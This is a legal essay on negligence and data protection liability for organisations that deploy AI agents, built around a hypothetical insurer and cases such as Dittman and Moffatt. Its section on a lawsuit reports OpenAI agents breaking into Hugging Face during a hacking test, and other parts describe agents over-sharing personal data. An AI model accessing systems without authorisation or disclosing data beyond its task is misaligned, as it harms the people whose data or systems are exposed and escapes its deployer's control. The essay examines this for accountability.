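# Reasonable care when deploying AI agents that handle personal data

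## AI agents, personal data and the two bodies of law that apply

An AI agent is software built on a language model that pursues a goal by planning steps and using tools such as mail, databases and browsers. Companies and public bodies now use agents to read correspondence, search customer records and answer people, work that clerks used to do. Much of this work involves personal data, which is information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, and some answers go out before any employee has seen them. When an agent discloses information it should have withheld, two bodies of law apply to the deployer, the organisation that put the agent to work. Negligence law lets an injured person claim compensation from someone who failed to take reasonable care. Privacy and security statutes require organisations to protect personal data even if no one has been harmed. Under both, the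 deployer's legal position depends largely on whether it took reasonable precautions.

### From chatbot to agent

Ordinary software follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance, so a program that sorts mail by policy number treats the same letter the same way every time. A chatbot built on a language model composes an answer to whatever someone types, but it produces only text, which a person has to act on before anything else happens. An agent can act without that person. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes agentic AI in its *Tech futures* report as generative AI combined with additional tools and new ways of interacting with the world. The ICO excludes chatbots not connected to outside tools, although some people call those agents too.

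Most agents work in a loop. The agent's software sends the language model text containing the goal, a list of available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model returns either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as searching a database for a surname. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. *Minding Mindful Machines* (Berrick, 2025), written for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, gives the example of a business that tells an agent to project six months of sales for its main product. Nobody specifies the steps. The agent may work out that it needs two years of past figures, fetch them with a retrieval tool, and turn to other documents if the figures are missing or wrong.

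Because the model picks the steps, the same input can lead to different actions on different days. Spain's data protection regulator, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), treats this as a weakness in its own right in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). It says that one different word fragment or a slow reply from another system can change the whole plan. This makes tests and audits done before launch less useful. The AEPD attributes the unpredictability to loose control over sources, software versions and memory, not to the nature of agents. That seems right for an agent that works only on a company's own well-kept records, but it is harder to accept for one that reads letters from the public, since no deployer controls what the public writes.

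Errors also build on one another. In the AEPD's illustration, an agent sends a badly framed query to a database, gets back only part of the data, treats it as complete, and then acts on the wrong conclusion. Even if each step has a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, a ten-step task has an almost 10% chance of containing at least one mistake.

The deployer decides how much of this runs unattended. The AEPD lists four arrangements: the agent proposes and a person does the work; the two collaborate; the agent acts, with a person there to consult or approve; or the agent acts and a person only watches.

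### An invented insurer

A hypothetical insurer with 200,000 customers runs an AI agent, built on a supplier's model, that reads incoming mail, looks up policy files, sends replies and stores information from past cases. Some of the files contain health data. The agent sends routine replies without an employee reading them first. A customer writes about a claim and receives a reply containing another customer's medical details.

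Suppose the first customer emails to complain that a physiotherapy bill is still unpaid. The email contains a name, an address and perhaps an account of the injury. The model then retrieves the policy file, which adds medical reports, bank details and the names of relatives or witnesses. The AEPD points out that an agent that searches mailboxes and customer databases will encounter data about many people who have nothing to do with its task.

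The insurer does not run the model on its own machines. Each turn of the loop therefore sends the accumulated text, including the email and whatever the agent has pulled from the file, to the model provider, the company that trains and supplies the model. The provider may receive the same medical report several times for a single reply to the customer. Records can also accumulate at the provider. The AEPD warns that if an organisation uses one model for several activities, the model's logs may hold prompts and inferences from all of them, combining facts about a person that the organisation had kept apart. A leak of those logs would then do more damage.

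Memory complicates the insurer's design. A language model retains nothing from one call to the next, so developers add memory as a separate component. Short-term memory holds the current task. Long-term memory carries over between tasks and may contain facts about a person, rules for doing the job, or past cases that serve as worked examples. The insurer's agent keeps past cases. When a new letter resembles an old one, the software adds the old case to the text sent to the model, so the model receives one customer's diagnosis along with another customer's question. The AEPD gives a nearly identical example, a customer-service agent that handles complaints, and asks whether such an agent needs past customers' personal data at all. A deployer can keep everything in one store and let the agent select what is relevant, or it can divide the store by activity, case and user. Most designs will fall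 between these two.

The agent also leaves an action log of what it read, which tools it called, what it sent, and under whose authority it acted. An insurer needs this log to find out what went wrong. But the log is another copy of sensitive material, and Berrick notes that action logs may qualify as personal data under privacy law.

An agent can also send out personal data, both in its reply to the customer and in its calls to other services. To check an invoice with a clinic's online service, for example, it has to tell the clinic whose invoice it means. The AEPD regards such calls as partial outputs in their own right, and the user and the deployer may never see them.

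The misdirected reply alone is not enough to tell what caused it. The agent may have opened the wrong file or drawn on the wrong memory. This would be over-sharing, a disclosure that the task did not require and no attacker provoked. Or the agent may have followed an instruction that someone hid in an email, a technique security researchers call prompt injection.

### Negligence

If the customer whose medical details leaked wants compensation, they must claim against a person or a company, because the agent has no legal personality. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) lists what a claimant in the United States must prove: a duty of care, a breach of that duty, causation and injury. The claim as a whole must be more likely true than not, and the details of these requirements vary by state.

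English law has much the same structure. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a government-backed group of lawyers, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement of how existing law deals with unintended harm. According to the summary in the law firm A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty and fell below the required standard, that this caused the loss, and that the loss was sufficiently foreseeable. The Taskforce sees no need for a separate AI regime and expects judges to extend existing principles case by case. It acknowledges that the unpredictable link between an AI system's inputs and outputs will make some cases hard.

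For the insurer's customer, the elements work out roughly as follows.

- **Duty:** the insurer had to take care of this customer's interests when it handled the file.
- **Breach:** it did less than a sensible insurer in its position would have done, perhaps by letting the agent remember diagnoses it had no use for.
- **Causation:** the disclosure would not have happened without that failure, and a disclosure of this general kind was foreseeable when the insurer set the agent running.
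- **Damage:** the customer suffered a harm that the courts recognise.

Damage may be the hardest of these to establish, because negligence claims typically involve bodily injury or property damage, and a leaked diagnosis usually causes neither. Ramakrishnan observes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid economic loss or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances. Choi finds American courts somewhat more open to claims over data breaches than to other claims for purely financial loss, but also reports that many scholars complain that judges dismiss privacy harms as too speculative.

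Policyholders also have a contract with the insurer, and the Taskforce expects that contract to come first where it settles who bears a loss. Negligence matters more for the relatives and witnesses named in the same files, because they usually have no such contract.

### Privacy and security statutes

Choi uses the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nobody to show that risky conduct alone does not support a negligence claim. The driver may get a ticket, but no one can sue for negligence. Privacy statutes are closer to the traffic code. If an employee of the insurer had caught the misdirected reply just before it was sent, nobody would have had a negligence claim, but a regulator could still have objected that the agent had access to far too much data.

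The best-known statute of this type is the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, of which the United Kingdom keeps its own version. It assigns duties by role. The controller decides why and how personal data are processed, and a processor handles the data on the controller's behalf and under its instructions. The insurer is plainly a controller, since it decided to answer claims letters and to use an agent to do so. According to the AEPD's analysis, an outside model service that receives personal data for that work is a processor, and so is a company that supplies the whole agent as a service. If a model provider used the letters to train its next model for its own purposes, the roles would have to be reassessed.

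To cut through what it calls technological fog, the AEPD sensibly suggests imagining people doing the agent's job. If an agent books business travel, for example, an office assistant doing the same job would read the same diary and contact the same hotels, and an outside travel agency would do so as a processor. The basic legal analysis stays the same in each case. The AEPD then asks what the agent adds, such as extra recipients, longer storage or new purposes. The comparison works for the insurer too, which would have had to answer for the mistake if a clerk had put the wrong medical report in an envelope. But it is only a starting point, because an agent, unlike a clerk, sends a copy of each file to a supplier in order to process it.

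Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to them. Accidents count, so the insurer's misdirected reply qualifies even if no hacker was involved. The term is easily confused with "breach" in negligence, which means a failure to take reasonable care. A personal data breach is an event rather than a judgement about conduct, so an insurer can suffer one despite good precautions or avoid one for years despite poor ones.

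Enforcement also differs. Under the GDPR, regulators can, without waiting for a victim to come forward, investigate a company, order it to change or stop what it is doing, and fine it. The regulation also gives individuals a right to compensation, and the insurer's customer might rely on that right alongside a negligence claim or instead of one.

One argument for having both negligence and data protection law is that statutory duties can require the investigation that fear of lawsuits discourages. Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis of liability for AI developers but warns that the prospect of being sued discourages them from investigating and disclosing risks they do not yet understand. A deployer has a similar reason not to investigate, because a memo about the dangers of the agent's memory could become evidence in court. Under data protection law, however, the AEPD expects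 a controller to map the data flows and document the role of every outside party. Lawyers often treat the two subjects separately. For example, the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes that the Taskforce's statement covers negligence but leaves out data protection.

### Reasonable precautions without settled practice

There is little doubt that existing law applies to AI agents. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* reports that four UK regulators have confirmed this for their own fields, including data protection. It is much less clear what the law requires in a particular case. Offices that employ human clerks have had a long time to learn what ordinary care involves, including who may open medical files. Choi argues that reasonableness works well as a standard where a community shares norms and less well where opinion is divided, and cites the long, unsuccessful effort to define reasonable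 practice in software development.

Courts have even less guidance and case law to rely on for agents. The ICO is still developing a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, and it states that its report is neither guidance nor a set of formal expectations. Few cases about liability for AI had reached the courts by July 2026 (4 Pump Court, *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026).

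The insurer had to take reasonable precautions before it let an agent answer its mail, but it did not have to guarantee that no letter would ever go astray. Because there is so little settled practice to compare against, it is hard to say which precautions were reasonable, or how anyone could later prove whether the insurer had taken them.

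## Who owes the duty when an agent acts

The insurer's customer can win a negligence claim only if the insurer owed a duty of care. American courts disagree about whether companies that hold personal data owe one, even when no AI agent is involved. Depending on the state, a company that leaks a medical report may face a trial over its precautions, or a judge may dismiss the claim without considering them.

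### Whether holders of data owe a duty at all

The main American decision in favour of a duty came from a lawsuit that employees filed against the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC) in 2014. They alleged that hackers had taken the names, Social Security numbers, tax forms and bank details of all 62,000 current and former staff, and that thieves had used the data to file fraudulent tax returns. UPMC had required staff to provide this information as a condition of employment. The employees said UPMC then kept it on a system without proper encryption, adequate firewalls or a sound way of checking who was logging in.

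Two lower courts dismissed the claim. The trial judge feared hundreds of thousands of similar lawsuits, found no generally accepted standard of care for protecting data, and pointed out that the legislature had required companies only to notify people after a breach. The appeal court added that storing records electronically benefits employees and consumers and that no precautions could prevent every breach. A deployer could make most of these arguments today, and the one about missing standards would be stronger for agents than it was for databases.

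In *Dittman v. UPMC*, Justice Baer (2018), writing for the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania, rejected these arguments. Pennsylvania courts apply a five-factor policy test before creating a new duty, but Baer found that this duty already existed. People whose own conduct creates a risk to others have long had to take reasonable care against it, and UPMC had created a risk by collecting the data and storing them on an internet-connected computer system. The hackers' crime did not excuse UPMC if it should have realised that a thief might exploit weak security. The notification statute did not matter either, because it covers only what a company must do after a breach.

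The court was ruling on UPMC's preliminary objections, so it took the employees' allegations as true. It decided that UPMC owed a duty but left open whether UPMC had breached it. The holding is also limited to employers. But the reasoning depends more on what the defendant did than on the employment relationship, and it fits the insurer well. The insurer requires medical reports before it pays a claim, stores them, and gives an agent access to them. UPMC could argue that it merely possessed its employees' data in the course of employing them. The insurer would find that argument harder to make because it connected an agent to 200,000 policy files. If the agent over-shares with no attacker involved, the insurer also cannot blame a third party's crime.

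*Dittman* also addressed a second obstacle, the economic loss rule. In its broad form, this rule bars recovery of financial losses in negligence unless the claimant also suffered physical injury or property damage. UPMC argued that most jurisdictions faced with data breach claims had dismissed them on this ground. A federal appeals court had also read Pennsylvania law that way in *Sovereign Bank v. BJ's Wholesale Club* (2008). Baer held that the rule's application depends on the source of the duty, not the type of loss. Claimants must sue under the contract if the duty comes only from a contract, but they can recover financial losses in negligence if the duty exists independently of any contract, as the duty to safeguard the employees' data did.

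The law firm Ropes & Gray (2019) described *Dittman* as the first state supreme court decision to formally recognise such a duty. The Washington Legal Foundation (2019) pointed out that intermediate appeal courts in other states had reached the opposite conclusion, and that *Dittman* might be an outlier. One of those earlier cases was *Cooney v. Chicago Public Schools* (2010), which Baer's opinion summarises. A mailing to former school employees had disclosed the personal information of more than 1,700 of them. The Illinois court refused to create a duty beyond the state's notification statute.

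Georgia's Supreme Court reached a similar result in *McConnell v. Department of Labor* (2019), after an official accidentally emailed a spreadsheet with the Social Security numbers of several thousand people to about 1,000 recipients. The court found that neither Georgia's statutes nor its earlier cases created a duty to protect the information. *Cooney* and *McConnell* are the more worrying precedents for the insurer's customer, because a misdirected reply is more like the accidental disclosures in those cases than the theft at UPMC.

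Later decisions have partly weakened both refusals. Illinois amended its statute to require reasonable security measures, and in *Flores v. Aon* (2023) an Illinois appeal court relied on that change to let a negligence claim proceed. In *Ramirez v. Paradies Shops* (2023) a federal appeals court applying Georgia law allowed a former employee to sue over a hack, reading *McConnell* as a case where the claimant had not shown that the harm was foreseeable. The trend seems to favour claimants, but a deployer with customers in many states still cannot assume that the same rule applies in each.

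English judges have also been reluctant to recognise a duty, but for a different reason. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court struck out a customer's negligence claim against an electronics retailer that hackers had attacked. Mr Justice Saini saw no need for a duty in negligence where data protection legislation already imposed one, and held that distress alone is not damage in negligence. An English customer of the insurer would therefore do better to rely on the UK GDPR. It is a separate question whether a customer in any of these places has suffered a loss that the courts will compensate.

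### Autonomy as an excuse

Even if the insurer did owe a duty, it might say that the agent, not the company, chose to send the wrong report. Air Canada made a similar argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI defences, recounts the case. In 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was travelling to a grandmother's funeral, to buy a full-fare ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. Air Canada refused the discount because its policy required passengers to apply before they flew. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

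British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages and fees. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers thought it should be obvious that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, whether the information came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The tribunal treated the claim as one for negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care and a failure to take reasonable care, and it found both. Its decisions do not bind other courts, and a chatbot that misstates a fare policy is very different from an agent that searches files and sends mail. *Moffatt* is mainly of historical interest as an early case in which a company tried the excuse and a tribunal rejected it.

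Since 1 January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred any defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" that allegedly harmed the plaintiff from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The ban applies to model providers as well as deployers. The section, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, defines AI broadly enough to cover both a simple scoring program and an agent. The legislature passed the ban even though the California committee knew of no defendant anywhere who had succeeded with this argument.

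The bill's opponents, the trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, worried that courts might read the ban too broadly and exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remained available, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). In the final text, subdivision (c) preserves every other affirmative defence, including evidence on causation and foreseeability, and evidence that someone else was partly at fault. If a California customer sued the insurer, it could still argue that:

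- a sensible insurer would not have foreseen a disclosure of this kind;
- the customer's loss had another cause, such as an earlier leak of the same report by a hospital;
- the model provider, a tool vendor or an attacker should bear some of the blame.

The insurer could also argue that it took reasonable care, because the customer still has to prove that it did not. The committee stressed that plaintiffs must still establish every element of their claims. Commentary on the legal news site Mondaq calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems right because the section does not make a deployer liable for everything its agent does.

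A defendant can no longer argue that the agent acted by itself, but may still be able to make much the same argument by saying that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. A great deal depends on how precisely the court describes the event. If the insurer had to foresee the exact sequence of searches and tool calls that led to the misdirected report, it would almost always escape liability. If it only had to foresee that an agent with access to medical files might send some of them to the wrong person, the argument would be much harder to make. The second approach fits better with the purpose of the law, since the first would give the best defence to those who deploy the least predictable agents.

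### The suit against OpenAI

On 29 September 2026, the New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco in an early attempt to use the section. The suit concerns the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI from accessing computer systems without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. LASST is not seeking damages.

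LASST is suing OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law rather than in negligence. It alleges that OpenAI violated the state's computer crime statute, which prohibits people from knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing someone else to do so. The Unfair Competition Law requires a private plaintiff to show an injury of its own, and Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that LASST claims to have diverted dozens of hours of staff time to briefing regulators and the public about the attack. LASST cites section 1714.46 to preempt the defense that the agents, not the company, did the hacking. In LASST's view, OpenAI is responsible as both the developer and the deployer of the AI.

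An OpenAI spokesperson called the Hugging Face incident serious, said the company had taken a series of actions in response, and called the lawsuit "completely without merit". The statement did not address section 1714.46. OpenAI may not need to rely on its agents' autonomy, because the case against it has at least two other weak points.

One problem is proving knowledge. Section 1714.46 removes a defence, but it does not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing. LASST seems aware of this. It alleges that employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or in wilful blindness, and points to OpenAI's decision to switch off its cyber safeguards for the test, according to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026). The law professor Paul Ohm raised a similar problem with the federal hacking statute in Senate testimony that autumn.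 He argued that laws built around a person's intentional access are badly suited to what agents do, though he did not regard agents as independent of their creators.

The other weak point is harm, because the section applies where AI has allegedly harmed the plaintiff, and Hugging Face, the obvious victim, is not a party. Bot Mutiny reports that LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, said the group went ahead with the case because Hugging Face was not taking action. A court might decide that hours spent on briefings are not enough harm and dismiss the case without interpreting the section.

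Section 1714.46 would probably be more useful to the insurer's customer than to LASST. A customer suing in negligence would have to prove that the insurer failed to take reasonable care, but not that it knew about or intended the disclosure. The customer would also be the person whose information leaked. Even so, Anthropic, which builds agents, has warned that liability for autonomous AI remains an open question, as Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*.

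### The Federal Trade Commission's position

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US consumer protection statute, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that the FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, spoke about agents at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. Ferguson criticised companies for describing agents in human terms, which he saw as a way of avoiding liability for results they had caused. He compared agents to tools, saying that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. He also said that it was too early for new legislation and that the FTC would use its existing powers.

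These were remarks at an event, not a rule, and the FTC would still have a lot to prove. In 2024 Ferguson dissented from an FTC settlement with Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought the agency had to show substantial injury that consumers could not avoid. The Commission later cancelled the settlement. It therefore now seems to hold companies responsible for their agents when there is evidence of harm, but not merely because someone might misuse a general-purpose tool. The FTC has also opened an investigation into AI developers and, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers*, plans to seek testimony from their executives.

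Ferguson's comparison works best when the agent does what someone told it to do. The insurer told its agent to answer a question about a physiotherapy bill, not to send out another customer's diagnosis. A closer analogy might be a machine its owner knows is erratic. The owner is responsible for deciding to run it near other people, but has not promised that it will never fail. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that under English law, responsibility for human agents and for machines is not absolute, and depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions the responsible party took.

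### Dividing responsibility among the companies involved

The insurer is rarely the only company involved. A model provider runs the language model, and a tool vendor may supply the connection to the mail system or the search function for policy files. The user is the person who gives the agent its tasks, in this case an employee in the claims department.

Reed and colleagues argue that nobody in such a chain sees all of it. The company that trained the model knows how it tends to fail but not what other companies will use it for, while the company that deploys it understands its own business but may never hear about weaknesses the developer has found. Some risks appear only when the parts are combined. A mail connector and a memory store might each work as designed but together put one customer's diagnosis in another customer's letter. Reed and colleagues would still hold the organisation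 using the AI mainly responsible, but would have regulators take more account of what each supplier contributed, knew and could have prevented.

European data protection law already divides responsibility by role. The ICO's *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, a consultation text, not final guidance, stresses that a party's role depends on who has real influence over the purposes and means of the processing. Calling a company a processor in a contract does not necessarily make it one. A company can also have different roles for different activities, so the parties have to assess each use of the data separately. The roles for the insurer's agent would probably be as follows.

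| Party | What it does | Likely role | What could change the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Decides to answer claims mail with an agent, and which files the agent can open | Controller | Another company also taking part in those decisions, which would make the two joint controllers |
| Model provider | Runs the model on text that the agent sends | Processor | Shared decisions about the processing, or reuse of the text for its own training |
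| Tool vendor | Hosts the mail connector or file search | Processor | Use of the data for its own purposes, such as building a marketing database |
| Claims employee | Gives the agent tasks and checks some of its replies | No separate role, because the employee acts for the insurer | Use of the files for private ends |

If the insurer downloaded a model and ran it entirely on its own machines, the developer might have no role in processing the customers' data.

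The model provider's role is the most disputed. The AEPD treats an outside model service as a processor when it handles data for the deployer's work. The ICO is less sure, because a company that rents a closed model often cannot see how the provider trained it, change how it works, or get enough information to judge the risks. The ICO therefore thinks developers and deployers will often be joint controllers, meaning they decide together why and how to process the data. Joint controllers must agree on who is responsible for what, but they need not share the responsibilities equally.

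The AEPD's view seems more workable for the insurer's ordinary mail. The insurer chooses the task, the files and the customers, and the ICO accepts that a processor can make day-to-day decisions about hardware and security. But the ICO is right that a deployer should not call itself the sole controller and then claim not to know how the service works. The ICO advises deployers in this position to demand the information they need or acknowledge that the developer controls part of the processing.

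Under the GDPR, an injured person can claim full compensation from any controller or processor that bears some responsibility for the damage, and the companies then divide the cost among themselves. If an insurer's AI agent picks the wrong file, the customer therefore does not have to work out which company's software caused the error before claiming against the insurer. A processor is liable only if it broke a GDPR rule specifically for processors or did not follow the controller's lawful instructions.

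### What a supplier contract must contain

Article 28 of the GDPR allows a controller to use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees of compliance, and requires a binding contract with each of them. The contract has to describe the subject and duration of the processing, its nature and purpose, the types of personal data, the groups of people concerned, and the controller's rights and obligations. It must also require the processor to:

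- process the data only on the controller's documented instructions, including any transfer outside the European Economic Area, unless the law requires otherwise;
- ensure that everyone with access to the data is under a duty of confidentiality;
- take appropriate security measures;
- follow the rules on bringing in further processors;
- help the controller respond when people exercise their rights, for example by asking for a copy of their data;
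- help the controller with security, breach notification and impact assessments;
- delete or return the data when the service ends, as the controller chooses;
- provide the information needed to demonstrate compliance, and allow audits.

These terms suit a payroll company better than an agent, because an agent's instructions cannot list every step as a payroll company's can. The insurer can still document the agent's limits, such as which files it may open, which services it may call and what it may store. If the only instruction were to "handle customer correspondence", the insurer would have little evidence that the provider's service had exceeded its instructions if it did something unexpected.

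The rules on further processors may cause more trouble. A processor needs the controller's written authorisation before bringing in another processor. If the controller has given general permission, the processor must still tell it of any change in time for it to object. An agent that can find and call new services mid-task could send personal data to a company that nobody at the insurer has approved. The simplest solution is to limit the agent to a fixed list of permitted services. The original processor must impose the same data protection obligations on any company it brings in, and remains fully liable to the controller for that company's performance.

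A contract can decide which company ultimately pays, but it cannot remove the insurer's own duties to its customers. Many deployers also have limited bargaining power. A small firm that buys access to a large provider's model usually has to accept standard terms and may never be able to inspect the provider's systems in person. The firm can still read the terms, choose the settings, and decide not to send medical reports to a service whose terms are inadequate.

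Reuse of data needs the most careful checking. The ICO gives an example much like a model provider training its next model on the insurer's letters. It treats the later training as a new purpose outside the customer's original instructions, so a supplier acting as a processor can go ahead only if the customer agrees to transfer the data to it as a separate controller. Under Article 28, a processor that decides for itself why and how to process data counts as a controller for that processing, whatever it is called in the contract.

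This makes the provider responsible for the training, but the insurer may still be responsible too. If the insurer agreed to terms that let the provider use the letters to "improve services", it allowed another company to use its customers' medical details for a purpose unrelated to their claims. It would need a legal justification for this, and health data require a particularly strong one. If the provider broke a clear contractual ban, the insurer would be in a much better position, especially if it had checked the relevant settings.

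### How a supplier's failure reached hundreds of companies

The theft of access tokens from Drift in 2025 shows how far a supplier's failure can spread. Drift was a chat agent sold by the software company Salesloft. Businesses put it on their websites to talk to potential buyers, and many connected it to their Salesforce customer databases. The connection used an access token, a digital key that lets one program into another without logging in each time.

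Attackers got into Salesloft's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code, in the first half of 2025. They later reached Drift's systems and took the tokens. Google's threat researchers reported that from 8 August to at least 18 August the attackers used these tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce databases, then searched that data for passwords and further keys. Google estimated that the attack might have affected more than 700 organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

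Because the tokens were genuine, the attackers could use the access that each business had granted to Drift and did not need prompt injection. Many of the people whose details they took had probably never heard of Salesloft. These people had given their information to a business that connected its database to a supplier, and the tokens were stolen from that supplier.

Under European rules, a business in this position would normally be the controller of its customer records, and Salesloft would be its processor for the chat service. The business would have to answer to its own customers and could then try to recover its costs from Salesloft. An affected business was not necessarily careless. One that had checked Salesloft's security and given Drift access to only a few sales contacts would have a good defence, whereas one that had let a website chat tool read its entire support history would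 find its decision harder to defend. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lost the text of customer support cases, some of which contained passwords and keys. In a public apology, it told its customers that it was responsible for its choice of tools. Although this was not an admission of negligence, it fairly describes the deployer's position.

### People who never chose the agent

Some of the people whose data an agent handles have no connection with the deployer or its suppliers. An agent connected to a private mailbox, for example, can read messages from friends, colleagues and doctors who never agreed to this. The Irish Data Protection Commission, the lead EU regulator for many of the largest technology companies, points out in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (4 December 2026) that connecting an agent to email or direct messages exposes the data of third parties who are likely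 to be unaware of the agent.

Several of the companies had planned to train AI models on data that their agents or similar tools extracted from private messages. The Commission told them that this would seriously intrude on users and non-users and would not comply with the GDPR, and it obtained commitments not to do it. It also told them that they could not train on health data and other specially protected categories unless they fully complied with the GDPR. Talks on that subject continue.

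The Commission expressly limits the statement to the use of personal data to train AI models, and says it will continue to assess other data protection issues that agents raise. It has not decided whether an agent may read a stranger's email to draft a reply. But its reasoning about training shows that a mailbox owner's permission does not by itself cover everyone who writes to that mailbox.

Someone who uses an agent only for personal correspondence usually falls outside the GDPR, which exempts purely personal and household activities. The exemption does not cover the company that supplies the agent, so the user's correspondents may have GDPR claims against the supplier but not against the user.

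The insurer cannot use the household exemption, and its obligations extend to everyone named in its files. A witness who sends it a statement about a car accident presumably expects an employee to read the statement, and perhaps a computer to sort it, but has no reason to expect a model provider to keep it for training. In a state that follows *Dittman*, the witness could argue, even without a contract, that the insurer created the risk by connecting the agent to its files and that its duty of care extends beyond its customers.

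## How negligence law decides how much care is enough

Once a court accepts that the insurer owed a duty to a customer or a witness, it must decide how much care the insurer should have taken. The standard is objective. A judge or jury compares what the insurer did with what a reasonable insurer would have done in its place. The managers' honest belief that the agent was safe makes no difference. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, points out that the law measures defendants against a reasonable person, not a more diligent one. A claimant therefore cannot win just by showing that a rival insurer had stricter safeguards.

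Herbosch also argues that using an agent does not raise the standard of care. The insurer owes its customers the same care as when clerks answered the mail, but must now exercise it by choosing a suitable agent and supervising it properly. Using an agent that makes fewer mistakes than people do may not be enough to meet that standard. In Herbosch's example, a doctor could be careless in relying on an agent that outperforms human doctors but is out of date and worse than others that are readily available. Similarly, an insurer whose agent misdirects half as many letters as its clerks did could still be careless if an easy change of settings would have prevented most of the remaining errors.

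People with special skills must meet a higher standard, that of a competent member of their profession. In England the usual test comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), under which doctors are generally not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what they did. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) concludes that *Bolam* still applies when clinicians use AI. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* reports that the Taskforce thinks professionals could be negligent for choosing an unsuitable model or failing to test its outputs. They could also be negligent for not using AI when their colleagues would have. However, the law firm DAC Beachcroft notes that adoption is so uneven that nobody yet knows how this standard will develop.

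The insurer handles medical reports every day, even though it is not a doctor. A court would probably expect more of it than of a shop with a mailing list, and would not excuse it for giving the project to inexperienced staff. It is less clear whether the people who configure the agent count as professionals. Herbosch reports that American courts have historically hesitated to hold programmers to a professional standard.

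### The Hand formula

The best-known attempt to say how much care is enough comes from the Second Circuit's decision in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). In January 1944 the barge *Anna C* lay at a pier in New York harbour with a cargo of flour. Its attendant, known as a bargee, had gone ashore the previous afternoon. While a tug was moving other barges nearby, two men from the tug adjusted the *Anna C*'s mooring lines badly, and six barges drifted away together. A tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*. Two tugs with pumps could have kept it afloat, but it sank because nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

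The court had to decide whether the barge's owner was partly to blame for its own loss. Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Leaving out a precaution is careless if B is less than P times L.

Hand did not put a number on any of them. He relied on the circumstances: short January days, a harbour crowded with wartime traffic, and a bargee who had been away for 21 hours without excuse. He held only that the owner should have had someone aboard during daylight working hours. The owner had to bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

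Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so the formula needs a small adjustment for data security. The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on a Reasonable Security Test* (2021), written by a working group of a US legal research institute, proposes this version:

B₂ − B₁ < (P × H)₁ − (P × H)₂

H is the magnitude of the harm. Subscript 1 refers to the security the organisation had, and subscript 2 to the security it would have had with a further precaution. Security is unreasonable if the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented.

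Suppose the insurer considers having an employee approve every reply that contains health data. In this invented example, approval cuts the chance of a serious leak from 2% a year to 0.5%, and a leak would cause a loss of £6 million. The expected loss falls from £120,000 a year to £30,000, so approval averts £90,000 a year in expected losses. By this test, at least, the insurer would be careless to leave out approval if it cost £60,000 a year, but not if it cost £150,000.

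The insurer is unlikely to know the probability that precisely. The results below assume that the true chance of a leak could be ten times lower or higher, and that approval still prevents three-quarters of leaks.

| Yearly chance of a leak without approval | With approval | Expected loss averted per year | If approval costs £60,000 | If approval costs £150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.05% | £9,000 | Reasonable to omit | Reasonable to omit |
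| 2% | 0.5% | £90,000 | Careless to omit | Reasonable to omit |
| 20% | 5% | £900,000 | Careless to omit | Careless to omit |

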